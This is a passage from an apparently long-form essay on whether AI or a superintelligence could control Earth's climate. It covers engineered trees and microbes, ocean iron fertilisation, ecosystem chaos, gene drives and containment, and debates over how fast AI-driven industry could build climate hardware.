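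Storage would be the first limit, because at 50 billion tonnes a year the plants would fill the 1,000 billion tonnes of usable underground space in 20 years. Freitas's earlier design avoids this by storing the carbon as diamond. The carbon from 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would fit in a diamond cube about 5 kilometres on a side. But turning carbon dioxide back into solid carbon takes at least as much energy as burning the carbon released, which is 9 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide. That is 14 times the minimum for capturing and burying the gas, and about what direct air capture uses today. Storing 50 billion tonnes a year as diamond would take at least 14 TW, or 70% of humanity's current energy use.

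## Using engineered organisms and directing ecosystems

Forests remove carbon dioxide from the air without the fans, filters and factories that carbon-capture plants need. They run on sunlight, repair themselves and reproduce. People who doubt that anyone can build enough machines therefore look to biology, because one well-designed organism could multiply until it covered a continent. Organisms can also make land more reflective, and a controller might want to change which species live where for reasons unrelated to temperature, such as ending malaria.

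### The carbon that plants already move

Each year, land plants take in about 220 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than they breathe out, and turn it into new leaves, wood and roots. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, fossil fuels will release 38.2 billion tonnes this year. Locking away 17% of each year's plant growth would match those emissions. *The Question of Global Warming* (Dyson 2008) gives a higher uptake, about 8% of the carbon dioxide in the air each year, or roughly 265 billion tonnes at today's concentration. That would lower the required share to 14%.

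Ecosystems keep very little of this growth for long, because most of it rots, burns or feeds animals within a few decades and the carbon returns to the air. The *Global Carbon Budget 2026* estimates that land took up a net 13 billion tonnes in 2025, excluding the effects of deforestation and other land-use changes. The extra sixth would have to come on top of that. As dry wood, it would weigh about 21 billion tonnes, ten times what the world's loggers cut each year. People already use or divert about a quarter of what land plants could produce, mostly for food, so the new storage would compete with farming unless it came from parts of the plant that nobody harvests.

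### Dyson's carbon-storing trees

Freeman Dyson proposed "carbon-eating trees" that would convert most of the carbon they absorb into a chemically stable form and bury it underground, or turn it into liquid fuel. In 2008 he thought genetic engineers would probably develop such trees within twenty years, and almost certainly within fifty. He wrote that replanting a quarter of the world's forests with them would halve the carbon dioxide in the air in about fifty years.

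He didn't show the calculation, but his numbers give roughly the same result. Forests account for about half of the growth of land plants, so a quarter of the forests would take up an eighth of the yearly total. An eighth of 8% is 1% of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide a year, or half of it in fifty years. That works only if the trees bury all the carbon they absorb, leaving none for wood or leaves, and if people emit nothing in the meantime. If the trees absorbed an eighth of 220 billion tonnes a year and buried two-thirds of it, they would remove about 18 billion tonnes, less than half of today's fossil emissions, and the carbon dioxide concentration would keep rising.

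RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, agreed that trees dropping diamonds instead of leaves might repair the atmosphere quickly, but objected that Dyson had overlooked how much carbon his preferred policy of business as usual would release. Storing that much carbon is the harder problem. Fifty years of fossil emissions at the present rate contain about 520 billion tonnes of carbon, more than all living plants do now, so most of it would have to go into soil in a form that microbes can't break down.

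Dyson's twenty-year period has two years left. The American company Living Carbon has planted engineered poplars in Georgia. It reported that its poplars grew up to 53% more above ground than ordinary poplars in a greenhouse trial of about five months. These trees are meant to grow faster, not to bury stable carbon. Plant biologists at the Salk Institute in California have a goal closer to Dyson's idea. They want crops with deeper roots that contain more suberin, a corky substance that decays slowly.

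### Faster photosynthesis and paler crops

Photosynthesis has room for improvement. Wheat and rice can in theory convert at most about 4.6% of the solar energy they receive into plant matter, and in real fields they usually convert less than half of that. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide inside the leaf, processes only a few molecules a second. About one time in four it captures oxygen instead, and the plant spends energy recycling the useless product. In 2019 a team in Illinois reported that tobacco plants with an engineered shortcut for this recycling grew about 40% heavier in the field. In 2025 chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used laboratory evolution to make a bacterial rubisco up to 25% more efficient in the presence of oxygen.

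Faster-growing crops would not necessarily store much more carbon, though. Crops take up roughly 19 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If every crop grew 40% faster and a tenth of the extra carbon stayed in the soil, the soil would store the equivalent of about 0.8 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 2% of fossil emissions. Farmers would also have to supply the extra water and nitrogen. Faster photosynthesis would help the climate more by feeding people from less land, if forests grew on the land that farmers gave up.

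Crops can also cool the ground by reflecting more light. Varieties of the same crop already differ in how waxy, hairy or pale their leaves are. In 2009 Andy Ridgwell and colleagues at the University of Bristol simulated a world whose crops reflected 24% of sunlight instead of 20%. Summers cooled by more than 1 °C across much of central North America and the middle latitudes of Europe and Asia.

More reflective crops would have only a small effect on the whole planet. About 185 W/m² of sunlight reaches the ground on average, and cropland covers about 3% of the Earth's surface. Reflecting an extra 4% of the sunlight that reaches cropland would therefore return roughly 0.2 W/m² averaged over the globe, and less after the atmosphere absorbs some on the way out. That is about a twentieth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and it assumes crops cover the fields all year. But more reflective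 crops could cool a chosen region in the season when heat does most harm, which a stratospheric layer cannot do, and farmers could undo the change by sowing different seed the next spring.

### Iron in the ocean

Plankton in parts of the Southern Ocean and the Pacific leave much of the nitrogen and phosphorus in the water unused because they lack iron. Adding a little iron makes them bloom. Some of the dead plankton and the droppings of animals that eat them then sink, carrying carbon into the deep sea, where it can stay for centuries.

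Adding a small amount of iron to the ocean might move a large amount of carbon into deep water. Researchers estimated that each atom of iron added in EIFEX, a 2004 experiment in the Southern Ocean, sent about 13,000 atoms of carbon into the deep ocean. By weight, that is roughly 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of iron. At that ratio, moving a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take about 100,000 tonnes of iron.

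How much carbon iron fertilisation sends to the deep ocean depends on what happens to the bloom. Scientists added iron to patches of open ocean 13 times between 1993 and 2009. This usually produced more plankton, but only EIFEX clearly showed a large share of the bloom, at least half, sinking below 1,000 metres. In 2009 the Indian-German LOHAFEX experiment fertilised 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. The water held too little silicon for diatoms, the glass-shelled algae that sank in EIFEX. Other algae grew instead, small animals ate them, and little carbon reached the deep ocean.

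Neither experiment ran long enough to reveal effects on fisheries or distant waters. Plankton that use up nitrogen in the Southern Ocean leave less in the currents that later carry nutrients to the tropics, which reduces plankton growth there and offsets part of the gain. The US National Academies judged in 2021 that the method might remove up to about a billion tonnes of CO2 a year, under 3% of fossil emissions. Treaties also restrict the method.

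### Organisms for dry land

Solé, Montañez and Duran-Nebreda (2015), in *Synthetic circuit designs for Earth terraformation*, proposed engineered organisms as an alternative to geoengineering hardware. They use "terraforming" to mean repairing the Earth's own ecosystems. They argue that engineers would have to build every aircraft or filter, whereas a released population of organisms would reproduce and spread to the scale required.

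They also see the danger in this, so each of their four designs ties the organism to something that limits it:

- Bacteria that live in partnership with a plant, as nitrogen-fixing bacteria do in the roots of beans, would spread only where the plant grows.
- Microbes in desert soil would release a substance that holds water. Plants would then grow better and shelter more microbes.
- Bacteria that feed on plastic waste, or fill cracks in concrete, would die out when the job was finished.
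- Microbes in sewers would do useful work there and die on reaching the sea, where the salt would kill them.

These are diagrams of how the organisms would interact, and the paper includes no gene designs or trials.

The desert design has the strongest case, because a small push might prevent a large loss. Solé, Maull and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Ecosystems*, report that drylands cover about 45% of the world's land and hold over a third of its people. Plants there help each other by shading the soil and keeping it moist. The authors describe this with a simple equation for the share of ground *x* that plants cover:

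rate of change of *x* = *r* × *x*² × (1 − *x*) − α × *x*

Here *r* is the strength of growth and α is the rate at which plants die. Growth depends on *x*² because plants grow better with neighbours. Cover can persist only while α is below *r*/4. As α rises to that value, cover shrinks to half the ground, and just above it the vegetation disappears altogether.

Suppose an engineered microbe raised *r* by 10%, from 1.0 to 1.1. The table shows the cover at which initially dense vegetation settles.

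| Death rate α | Cover without the microbe | Cover with the microbe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.24 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.26 | none | 62% |
| 0.28 | none | none |

At a death rate of 0.26, a slight improvement in growth determines whether the land is dry grassland or desert. But even with the microbe, the plants recover only if they still cover more than 38% of the ground, so a controller that waited until the land was bare would have to replant it as well as release the microbe. The equation leaves out weather, grazing and variation between places, and nobody can yet locate the threshold of a real grassland to within a few per cent.

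People have restored some damaged soils with natural cyanobacteria, microbes that photosynthesise and bind the soil surface. Engineered strains would first have to survive among the microbes already there. *Describing the Persistence Landscape for Introducing Microbes into Complex Communities* (2025) lists the factors that determine whether introduced microbes persist, including competition for food, the defences of resident cells and changes in conditions over space and time, and identifies large gaps in what microbiologists know about each.

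Solé and colleagues find this difficulty reassuring. They note in their 2015 paper that winds and water constantly scatter microbes around the world, and that most newcomers die or fit in without much effect. That is a fair reply to fears of a runaway microbe, but it also makes a useful one less likely to spread. An organism that could displace resident microbes across a continent would be an exception to this pattern, so the pattern would not show that releasing it was safe.

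### What AI can design so far

AI has become much better at designing the parts of organisms. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature. His group and others have since used generative models to design working enzymes, although the best natural enzymes are usually much faster. The company Profluent used a language model trained on protein sequences to design a gene editor that works in human cells.

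Genome design has started with very small genomes. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Each genome had around 5,400 letters and followed the plan of a well-studied natural virus. The smallest known genome of a cell that can grow on its own in the laboratory has about 530,000 letters, and a poplar tree's has over 400 million.

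The lack of data on what genomes do is a bigger obstacle than their length. When biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute built that minimal cell in 2016, they did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did. An AI model can learn which sequences resemble working ones without anyone knowing why they work, as the virus designs show. But it learns from existing sequences and measurements, and few measurements link a tree's genome to what happens to its carbon after thirty years in soil.

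A superintelligence could probably design better enzymes with far fewer trials, and researchers can test an enzyme in days. Testing a tree takes years, and a forest takes decades. Greater intelligence should therefore help most with molecules and microbes, and less with the trees on which Dyson's plan depends.

### When living things changed the planet before

Natural organisms have already changed the atmosphere much more than any of these schemes would. Cyanobacteria began making oxygen at least 2.4 billion years ago, when the air held almost none. For perhaps hundreds of millions of years, iron and volcanic gases used up the oxygen as fast as the microbes made it. After oxygen began to build up in the air, it took well over a billion more years to approach today's level.

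The floating fern *Azolla* is a closer parallel to carbon storage. About 49 million years ago, fresh water lay over much of the Arctic Ocean, and the fern repeatedly covered it. Dead ferns sank into water without oxygen and barely rotted. They buried carbon equivalent to an estimated 3,300–13,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to lower the atmospheric concentration by 55 to 470 ppm and perhaps help cool the planet.

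The *Azolla* event lasted about 800,000 years. By the highest estimate, the ferns buried about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and fossil emissions are now about 2,400 times greater. The precedents are good evidence that living things can shift a planet's climate, but not that they can do so in decades. A faster version would need to bury a far larger share of plant growth than any natural ecosystem has buried over a wide area.

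### Keeping an engineered trait

Unlike a machine, a population of engineered organisms does not keep the design its makers gave it. Any trait that uses energy puts its carrier at a disadvantage against relatives that have lost the trait by mutation. Solé and colleagues draw this loss as an arrow from the engineered strain back to the wild one.

The time this takes depends on the cost of the trait. Suppose an engineered microbe reproduces 5% more slowly than its wild relative, and one cell in a million has already lost the trait. The share of reverted cells relative to engineered ones then grows by 5% each generation, and the two are equal after

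*n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 283 generations

At one generation a day, that is about nine months. If the trait reduces fitness by only 1%, it takes nearly four years. New mutations keep adding reverted cells, so the real times are somewhat shorter. Trees breed too slowly for reversion to matter within a century, but a tree that buried most of its carbon would have less left for its trunk and leaves, and ordinary neighbours would soon overshadow it. Foresters would have to keep clearing those neighbours, so the trees would need to be managed as a very large plantation instead of spreading on their own.

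Solé and colleagues try to design the trait so that it benefits the organism carrying it. A microbe that holds water in the soil gets more plants to live among, so losing the trait would hurt it. This works for water, but carbon that stays underground for centuries doesn't benefit nearby organisms. Designers might link carbon storage to something useful to the plant, such as roots that resist drought. Even so, Denton and Gokhale (2019) point out in *Synthetic Mutualism and the Intervention Dilemma* that changing one interaction between species can influence a whole ecosystem, and that predicting the result takes a great deal of understanding.

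### Chaos in food webs

Ecosystems can be chaotic even when their surroundings hardly change. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) studied plankton from the Baltic Sea, kept in 90 litres of water under steady light, temperature and salinity. Twice a week for 2,319 days, researchers counted ten groups of organisms, from bacteria to small crustaceans. The numbers rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more and never settled.

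The team trained a small neural network to predict each group's numbers from past counts. Its forecasts captured 70–90% of the variation for most species a few days ahead, but lost most of that accuracy by 15 to 30 days. The team also measured how fast similar states of the community diverged. One method gave a rate of about 0.057 per day, which means that differences double every 12 days, but this method can mistake random noise for chaos. A second method, based on a fitted model of the food web, gave a doubling time of about 17 days and is the stronger evidence. The experiment used only one container, so nobody knows how a second would have behaved.

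Chaos also seems to be common in wild populations. The most cautious of three statistical methods found it in about a third of 172 long records. Older analyses had found it in far fewer, partly because many modeled each species from its own past numbers alone and treated the other species as noise. The cautious method detected chaos in 81% of the records for plant plankton, 43% for insects and 16% for mammals. Some of that difference may arise because records of long-lived animals cover few generations. Where the method found chaos, forecast errors grew about ten times more slowly for a millionfold increase in body mass.

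Chaos can arise even without a complicated food web. In *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations*, the populations of two types of the gut bacterium *E. coli* fluctuated chaotically when researchers alternately fed and starved them. The researchers suggest that such cycles of feast and famine are widespread in soils, guts and the sea.

As with the weather, frequent measurement can extend forecasts of an ecosystem. *Probing the limits of predictability* (Massoud, Huisman and colleagues, 2018) applied data assimilation to a plankton experiment of more than 2,600 days, and regularly correcting the model with fresh counts extended its useful forecasts. A controller can also exploit chaos in a food web, at least in laboratory jars. *Chaos and population control of insect outbreaks* (Desharnais, 2001) used a mathematical model of flour beetles to find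 the states in which adding a few adults would calm the population's swings. Adding beetles at those moments kept numbers well below the peaks in untreated jars, while adding them at other moments did not.

The method needs a good model of the species and a count of the whole population. Both are feasible for beetles in flour, but a hectare of forest soil contains thousands of species that nobody has named. A controller might do better to aim for totals. *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species* (Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte, 2024) describes a model community in which each species switched unpredictably between rarity and abundance, while the overall mix of rare and common species stayed the same. If real ecosystems behave like this, a controller could hope to manage how much carbon a forest or a stretch of sea takes up without knowing which species will absorb it. This approach would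 not help to save a particular species.

### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in the Arizona desert, was the most ambitious attempt to keep an ecosystem in a chosen state. It held about 200,000 cubic metres of air and a small rainforest, desert, ocean and farm. Eight people moved in for two years in September 1991, intending to live on what the building produced and recycled.

In the first 16 months of the Biosphere 2 experiment, oxygen fell by an average of 140 parts per million a day, from about 21% of the air to about 14%, which gave the people inside roughly as much oxygen as a climber gets at 3,000 metres or more. The operators then pumped oxygen in. Hawkins (2023), who develops a simulation of the building, explains that the cause was puzzling because carbon dioxide did not rise as expected. Microbes in the soil had consumed the oxygen and made carbon dioxide, but the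 building's bare concrete had absorbed much of it before plants could turn it back into oxygen.

Its designers knew about both processes but underestimated how active they would be. The building was unusually airtight, losing less than a tenth of its air a year. In a leakier one, outside air would have hidden the decline, and people might not have noticed the fault. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects also died out, while ants and cockroaches multiplied.

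Biosphere 2 is an imperfect guide to the Earth. It held very little air for its amount of soil and vegetation, so carbon dioxide passed through its plants in a few days, compared with about a dozen years on Earth by Dyson's estimate. A controller would therefore have much more time to react on Earth. But the operators of Biosphere 2 could measure everything within a short walk, and they had a supply of oxygen from outside.

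Tighter control has worked on a smaller scale. BIOS-3, a Soviet facility that grew plants to renew the air for two or three people, ran for five months with constant human supervision. Solé and colleagues (2024) describe a model of BIOS-3 in which even a small disturbance upsets the balance, so someone has to keep adjusting it. They suggest adding a diverse community of engineered microbes that would regulate itself, as happens in a few simple models. Evidence from existing closed systems favours constant supervision over self-regulation.

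### Gene drives

Gene drives are the closest we have to a working tool for changing wild populations. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome in the parent's reproductive cells, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread even if it harms the animals that carry it.

If *q* is the share of gene copies in the population that contain the drive, and *c* is the fraction of cases in which copying succeeds, the share in the next generation is

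*q* next = *q* + *c* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

If mating is random and carriers aren't harmed, a gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1% and copies itself successfully 95% of the time reaches 42% after six generations, 87% after eight and more than 99% after ten. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1%.

In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive disrupting female development had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. In later tests, it wiped out populations in much larger cages within about a year. Earlier drives had failed because mutations that blocked the copying appeared and spread. The 2018 team avoided this by targeting a stretch of DNA that can hardly change without preventing the mosquitoes from reproducing. But wild populations are vastly larger, so a rare blocking mutation is more likely to appear in them.

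By the end of 2025, no one had reported releasing an engineered gene drive in the wild. The best-funded project, Target Malaria, released modified male mosquitoes that carried no drive in Burkina Faso in August 2025, and the government suspended the project's work the same month.

Gene drives have narrow uses for climate control. They work only in species that reproduce sexually, which excludes bacteria and most plankton blooms. They also spread over generations, and the ten generations that take mosquitoes about a year would take many forest trees two centuries or more. A drive could perhaps protect the carbon in forests by suppressing an insect that kills trees, but that insect may also feed birds or pollinate plants. Models could predict the drive's spread much better than the effects of suppressing the insect.

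### Releases that nobody can recall

An operator could not undo the release of an engineered organism just by stopping, because the organism would keep reproducing. By contrast, most particles sprayed into the stratosphere would be gone within two or three years after spraying stopped. Releasing a second gene drive to overwrite the first might undo its effect, but it would leave modified genes in the population and could also fail.

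The cactus moth is an example of both the power and the risk of directing ecosystems. Australia imported its eggs from Argentina in 1925 to fight prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun about 24 million hectares. Within about eight years the caterpillars had destroyed most of it at tiny cost. This was one of the most successful deliberate changes to an ecosystem. Other countries, including some in the Caribbean, then introduced the moth too. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti, and nobody has been able to remove it.

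As a safeguard, engineers have made some laboratory bacteria that survive only if someone supplies a chemical that does not occur in nature. In tests, fewer than one cell in a trillion escaped this dependence. That rate is low enough for a laboratory flask, but not for release across a landscape. A programme that spread a billion cells on every square metre of a million square kilometres would release 10²¹ of them, and at one in a trillion about a billion would escape. Most of these would probably die, but not because of the safeguard. Crews would also have to spread the chemical over the same area, which would remove the main advantage of using an organism that sustains itself.

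So a planner must trade spread against containment. Crops are easy to control but need replanting, while a self-spreading microbe costs little but can't be recalled. The organisms designed by Solé and colleagues fall in between because their habitat limits their spread, but only until they evolve or reach a similar habitat elsewhere.

Some organisms may be too dangerous to make. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They warned that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such cells, and that few natural enemies would keep them in check. They recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They thought such cells were at least a decade away, but better design tools could shorten that time.

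Testing before release would catch some mistakes. Trials in a cage or greenhouse can show whether an organism survives and keeps its engineered trait, but they can't include every species it would meet outdoors, or enough individuals to reveal a one-in-a-trillion mutation. An outdoor trial large enough to reveal such problems could itself cause the organism to spread permanently.

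## How much faster a superintelligence could build and deploy the hardware

Nobody has built the high-altitude aircraft, the carbon-capture industry or the space sunshade that climate control would need. A superintelligence could presumably design them faster than people can, but how much time that would save depends on how much of the work is design.

Design sometimes takes up very little of the time needed to develop and deploy a technology. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days. Vaccines usually take many years, though, and much of the time saved came from governments paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

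### What limits the returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed and can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He expects shortages of five things other than intelligence to limit such a system, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

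The first is the speed of physical processes. Experiments take time, and many must be done in sequence. Suppose an operator of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) raised the dose in five steps to check how the droplets grew. Because particles stay up for about a year, the layer would take about 2.3 years to move 90% of the way to each new level, so the five steps would last more than eleven years. A clever operator could estimate each final level from the first few months of data and move on sooner, though probably not in weeks.

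A lack of data can also slow progress. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. He thinks a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. For the climate, the equivalent would be more satellites and better instruments inside clouds, but no instrument can measure the monsoon in a warmer, shaded world before that world exists.

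His third limit, intrinsic complexity, covers chaotic systems, which he expects even very powerful AI to predict only marginally further ahead than today's computers can. This agrees with the apparent limit of two to three weeks for daily weather forecasts. Intrinsic complexity hardly matters for the global average temperature.

The fourth is people, including their laws and habits. Amodei lists supersonic flight among the working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Aircraft for SAI would cruise at about Concorde's altitude or higher and release a substance that many people would object to.

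The last limit is physical law, which Amodei illustrates with the line "Pudding does not unstir". Carbon dioxide can be removed from the air, but this takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy per tonne, whoever designs the machine.

Amodei argues that, over time, intelligence finds ways around the first four limits, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal trial. Critics go further and doubt that anyone can be confident a given bottleneck has no way around it. Amodei's best evidence is that biology advances largely through a few important discoveries, perhaps one a year, which often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such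 discoveries ten times as often.

If he is right, the filter materials for carbon capture and the enzymes of photosynthesis are good candidates for rapid progress, because researchers can test them in days. The argument applies much less to pipelines, whose designers already know what to do.

### Why a million researchers are not a million times faster

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different tasks and combine the results. Two teams that do the same work are no better than one. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because they need time to make improvements, test them and build on what they learn.

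Suppose a new aircraft takes ten years to develop, with four spent on design, analysis and paperwork and six on building, flying and testing. AI that did the first part a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over six years. To cut it to about three, the AI would also have to halve the time spent on the physical work.

Trammell doesn't think this limit is permanent. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, let more people test ideas at the same time. Fast emulators of climate models do this for climate research, within the limits of the models they copy. Trammell also notes that copies of one AI system tend to share biases. If a million copies all misjudged how tropical clouds respond to warming, their number alone wouldn't correct the mistake.

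### The case for very fast construction

Some researchers think robots could shorten the physical work too. Factories today can make machines but not workers. Damon Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this will change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Once AGI can run robots, factories can make their own workforce.

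Binder estimates the resulting growth from input–output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The method of finding the fastest possible growth comes from von Neumann, the mathematician who hoped to control the weather. For an economy with one product, it comes down to

*g* = (1 − *a*) / *k* − *d*

where *g* is the yearly growth rate, *a* is the share of output that production uses up as materials and energy, *k* is the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *d* is the share of them that wears out each year. Take *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1 for illustration. If all the remaining output goes into new machines, *g* is 0.73 and the economy doubles in about eleven months. If people consume four-fifths of what remains, it doubles in about ten years.

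Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes this. He assumes American production methods from 2017 and no new technology. In an interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, he defended roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

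The first doubling would be slower because few robots exist. Binder expects the economy's first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The world now generates about 3.5 terawatts (TW) of electricity on average. If the whole world kept to this schedule, the first doubling would add slightly more than the 3.1 TW needed to capture 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with today's filters.

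In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and MacAskill go further and discuss a case for doubling times of a week. They also discuss a sequence that runs from AI directing human workers, through machines that reproduce themselves, to manufacturing with atomic precision. The last stage is the nanofactory that Freitas's cheap carbon filters depend on.

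Growth that fast would soon reach the planet's limits. Fourteen doublings would take humanity's energy use, now 20 TW, past all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the climate would suffer much earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which now averages about 0.04 W/m² over the globe. After six or seven doublings, that heat would match the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Solar panels would add less heat than nuclear plants, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. An economy that doubled on coal and gas would harm the climate even sooner, but Binder estimates that giving up those fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

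There is some historical support for Binder's tables. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. His projection tested the method on a slowly changing economy, so it is weak evidence about one without workers. Wartime aircraft production is more direct evidence about speed. American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every 17 months on average. They did this with human workers, most of whom came from other jobs.

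### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains that AI's benefits and harms come when people use it, and that making it available is only the first step. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

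These figures predate the latest systems, and use has grown since. The historical evidence is stronger. Working electric motors existed in the late 1800s, but Roots of Progress notes that they took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big motor. To gain more, they had to redesign the building and equipment around many small ones. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

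Testing also adds delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers of self-driving cars have to wait for failures on real roads to learn from, and how the public may refuse to be test subjects. Car companies could begin in a few quiet suburbs, but a test of SAI large enough to show its effect on the monsoon would include everyone who depends on the monsoon.

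The kind of hardware needed to control the climate has often taken a long time to build. Boeing launched its 777X airliner in 2013 and in late 2025 delayed the first delivery to 2027. The International Energy Agency found that major mines opened in the 2010s had taken about 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, and construction accounted for only a few of those years.

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Regulation in one country would push factories to another. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even expensive ore would hardly slow the rest of the economy.

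The two sides disagree partly because Narayanan and Kapoor describe existing organisations that have to change how they work, while Binder describes new factories that never had human staff. Climate hardware would be mostly new, which favours Binder's view. But the growth he describes comes from reinvestment, and a plant that buries carbon dioxide produces nothing that can be used to build the next one, so someone would have to keep choosing to pay for it. That would get easier as the economy grows, since after four doublings the same plants would take a sixteenth of their original share of output.

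SAI needs a few hundred aircraft and one operator, so slow adoption across the economy would hardly delay it. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar exception for misuse in *AI as Normal Technology*, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. Certification also matters less to a government in a hurry. In the 1950s, Lockheed's U-2 spy plane, which could fly above 20 kilometres, first flew about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it. The U-2 carried a small load of cameras, and a tanker with a 20-tonne payload is much harder to build. Still, comparing the U-2 with the 777X suggests that much of the usual delay comes from civil certification and commercial caution, which better engineering alone would not remove.

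### Where AI stands, and when it might do this work

Current AI can do some of the intellectual work but little of the physical work. Binder reported in August 2026 that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He judged that the systems were not close to AGI and said his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Robots can do physical tasks such as folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

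Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In 2024 Amodei thought that AI of the kind he described could arrive as early as 2026, and in a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still put it just a few years away. In July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032 for a general system that can pass as human under two hours of hostile questioning and assemble a model car. When the median was 2033, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2028 to 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to name a date. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like 2025, and they doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, although they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

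### Delays that belong to the Earth

Some delays would remain even after every factory was running. The shortest is the year or so that particles stay in the stratosphere, since nobody can remove them. Releasing them lower or nearer the poles would shorten their stay, but the same cooling would then require more flights.

The surface of the ocean takes several years to respond. In Soldatenko and Yusupov's simple model, about two-thirds of the eventual change in surface temperature arrives in the first six years. A controller can shorten this delay by applying more forcing at first. In the model, a steady 1.33 W/m² would take 13 years to produce 90% of a 1 °C cooling, but twice that would produce the full degree in four years, after which the controller could halve the forcing. The faster cooling would disrupt rainfall more abruptly, especially the monsoons. More aircraft would shorten the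 delay, while extra intelligence would help only in judging when to reduce the forcing.

Stronger forcing helps much less in the deep ocean. If the Earth gains 1 W/m² throughout, warming the whole ocean by one degree takes about 340 years, and cooling it by one degree at the same rate of heat loss takes just as long. The ocean also takes roughly a thousand years to turn over. An operator could therefore restore the surface temperature of 1990 within a decade or two, but the deep water would still be warmer and thermal expansion would keep sea level higher.

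Ice sheets would be even slower to rebuild. Snow adds about 700 billion tonnes a year to Greenland's ice, which weighs about 2.7 million billion tonnes. Even if no ice melted or broke off, snowfall would take nearly 4,000 years to replace all of it and nearly 400 to replace a tenth. A much larger industry might get around this limit by pumping seawater three kilometres up onto the Antarctic ice, where it would freeze. This could cancel today's sea-level rise of about 4 millimetres a year. By a rough calculation, the pumps would need at least 1.3 TW, about 7% of the energy humanity uses, and nobody knows how the ice would respond to the weight.

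Delays in working with trees come partly from biology and partly from ignorance. Aspens normally take eight years or more to flower, which slows breeding. In 1995 Detlef Weigel and Ove Nilsson inserted a gene from a small weed, and their aspens flowered within about five months. A superintelligence could probably find more shortcuts like this. But a tree still has to grow before it stores much carbon, and only waiting fifty years would show for certain whether buried carbon stays in soil that long.

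### A timetable for each means of control

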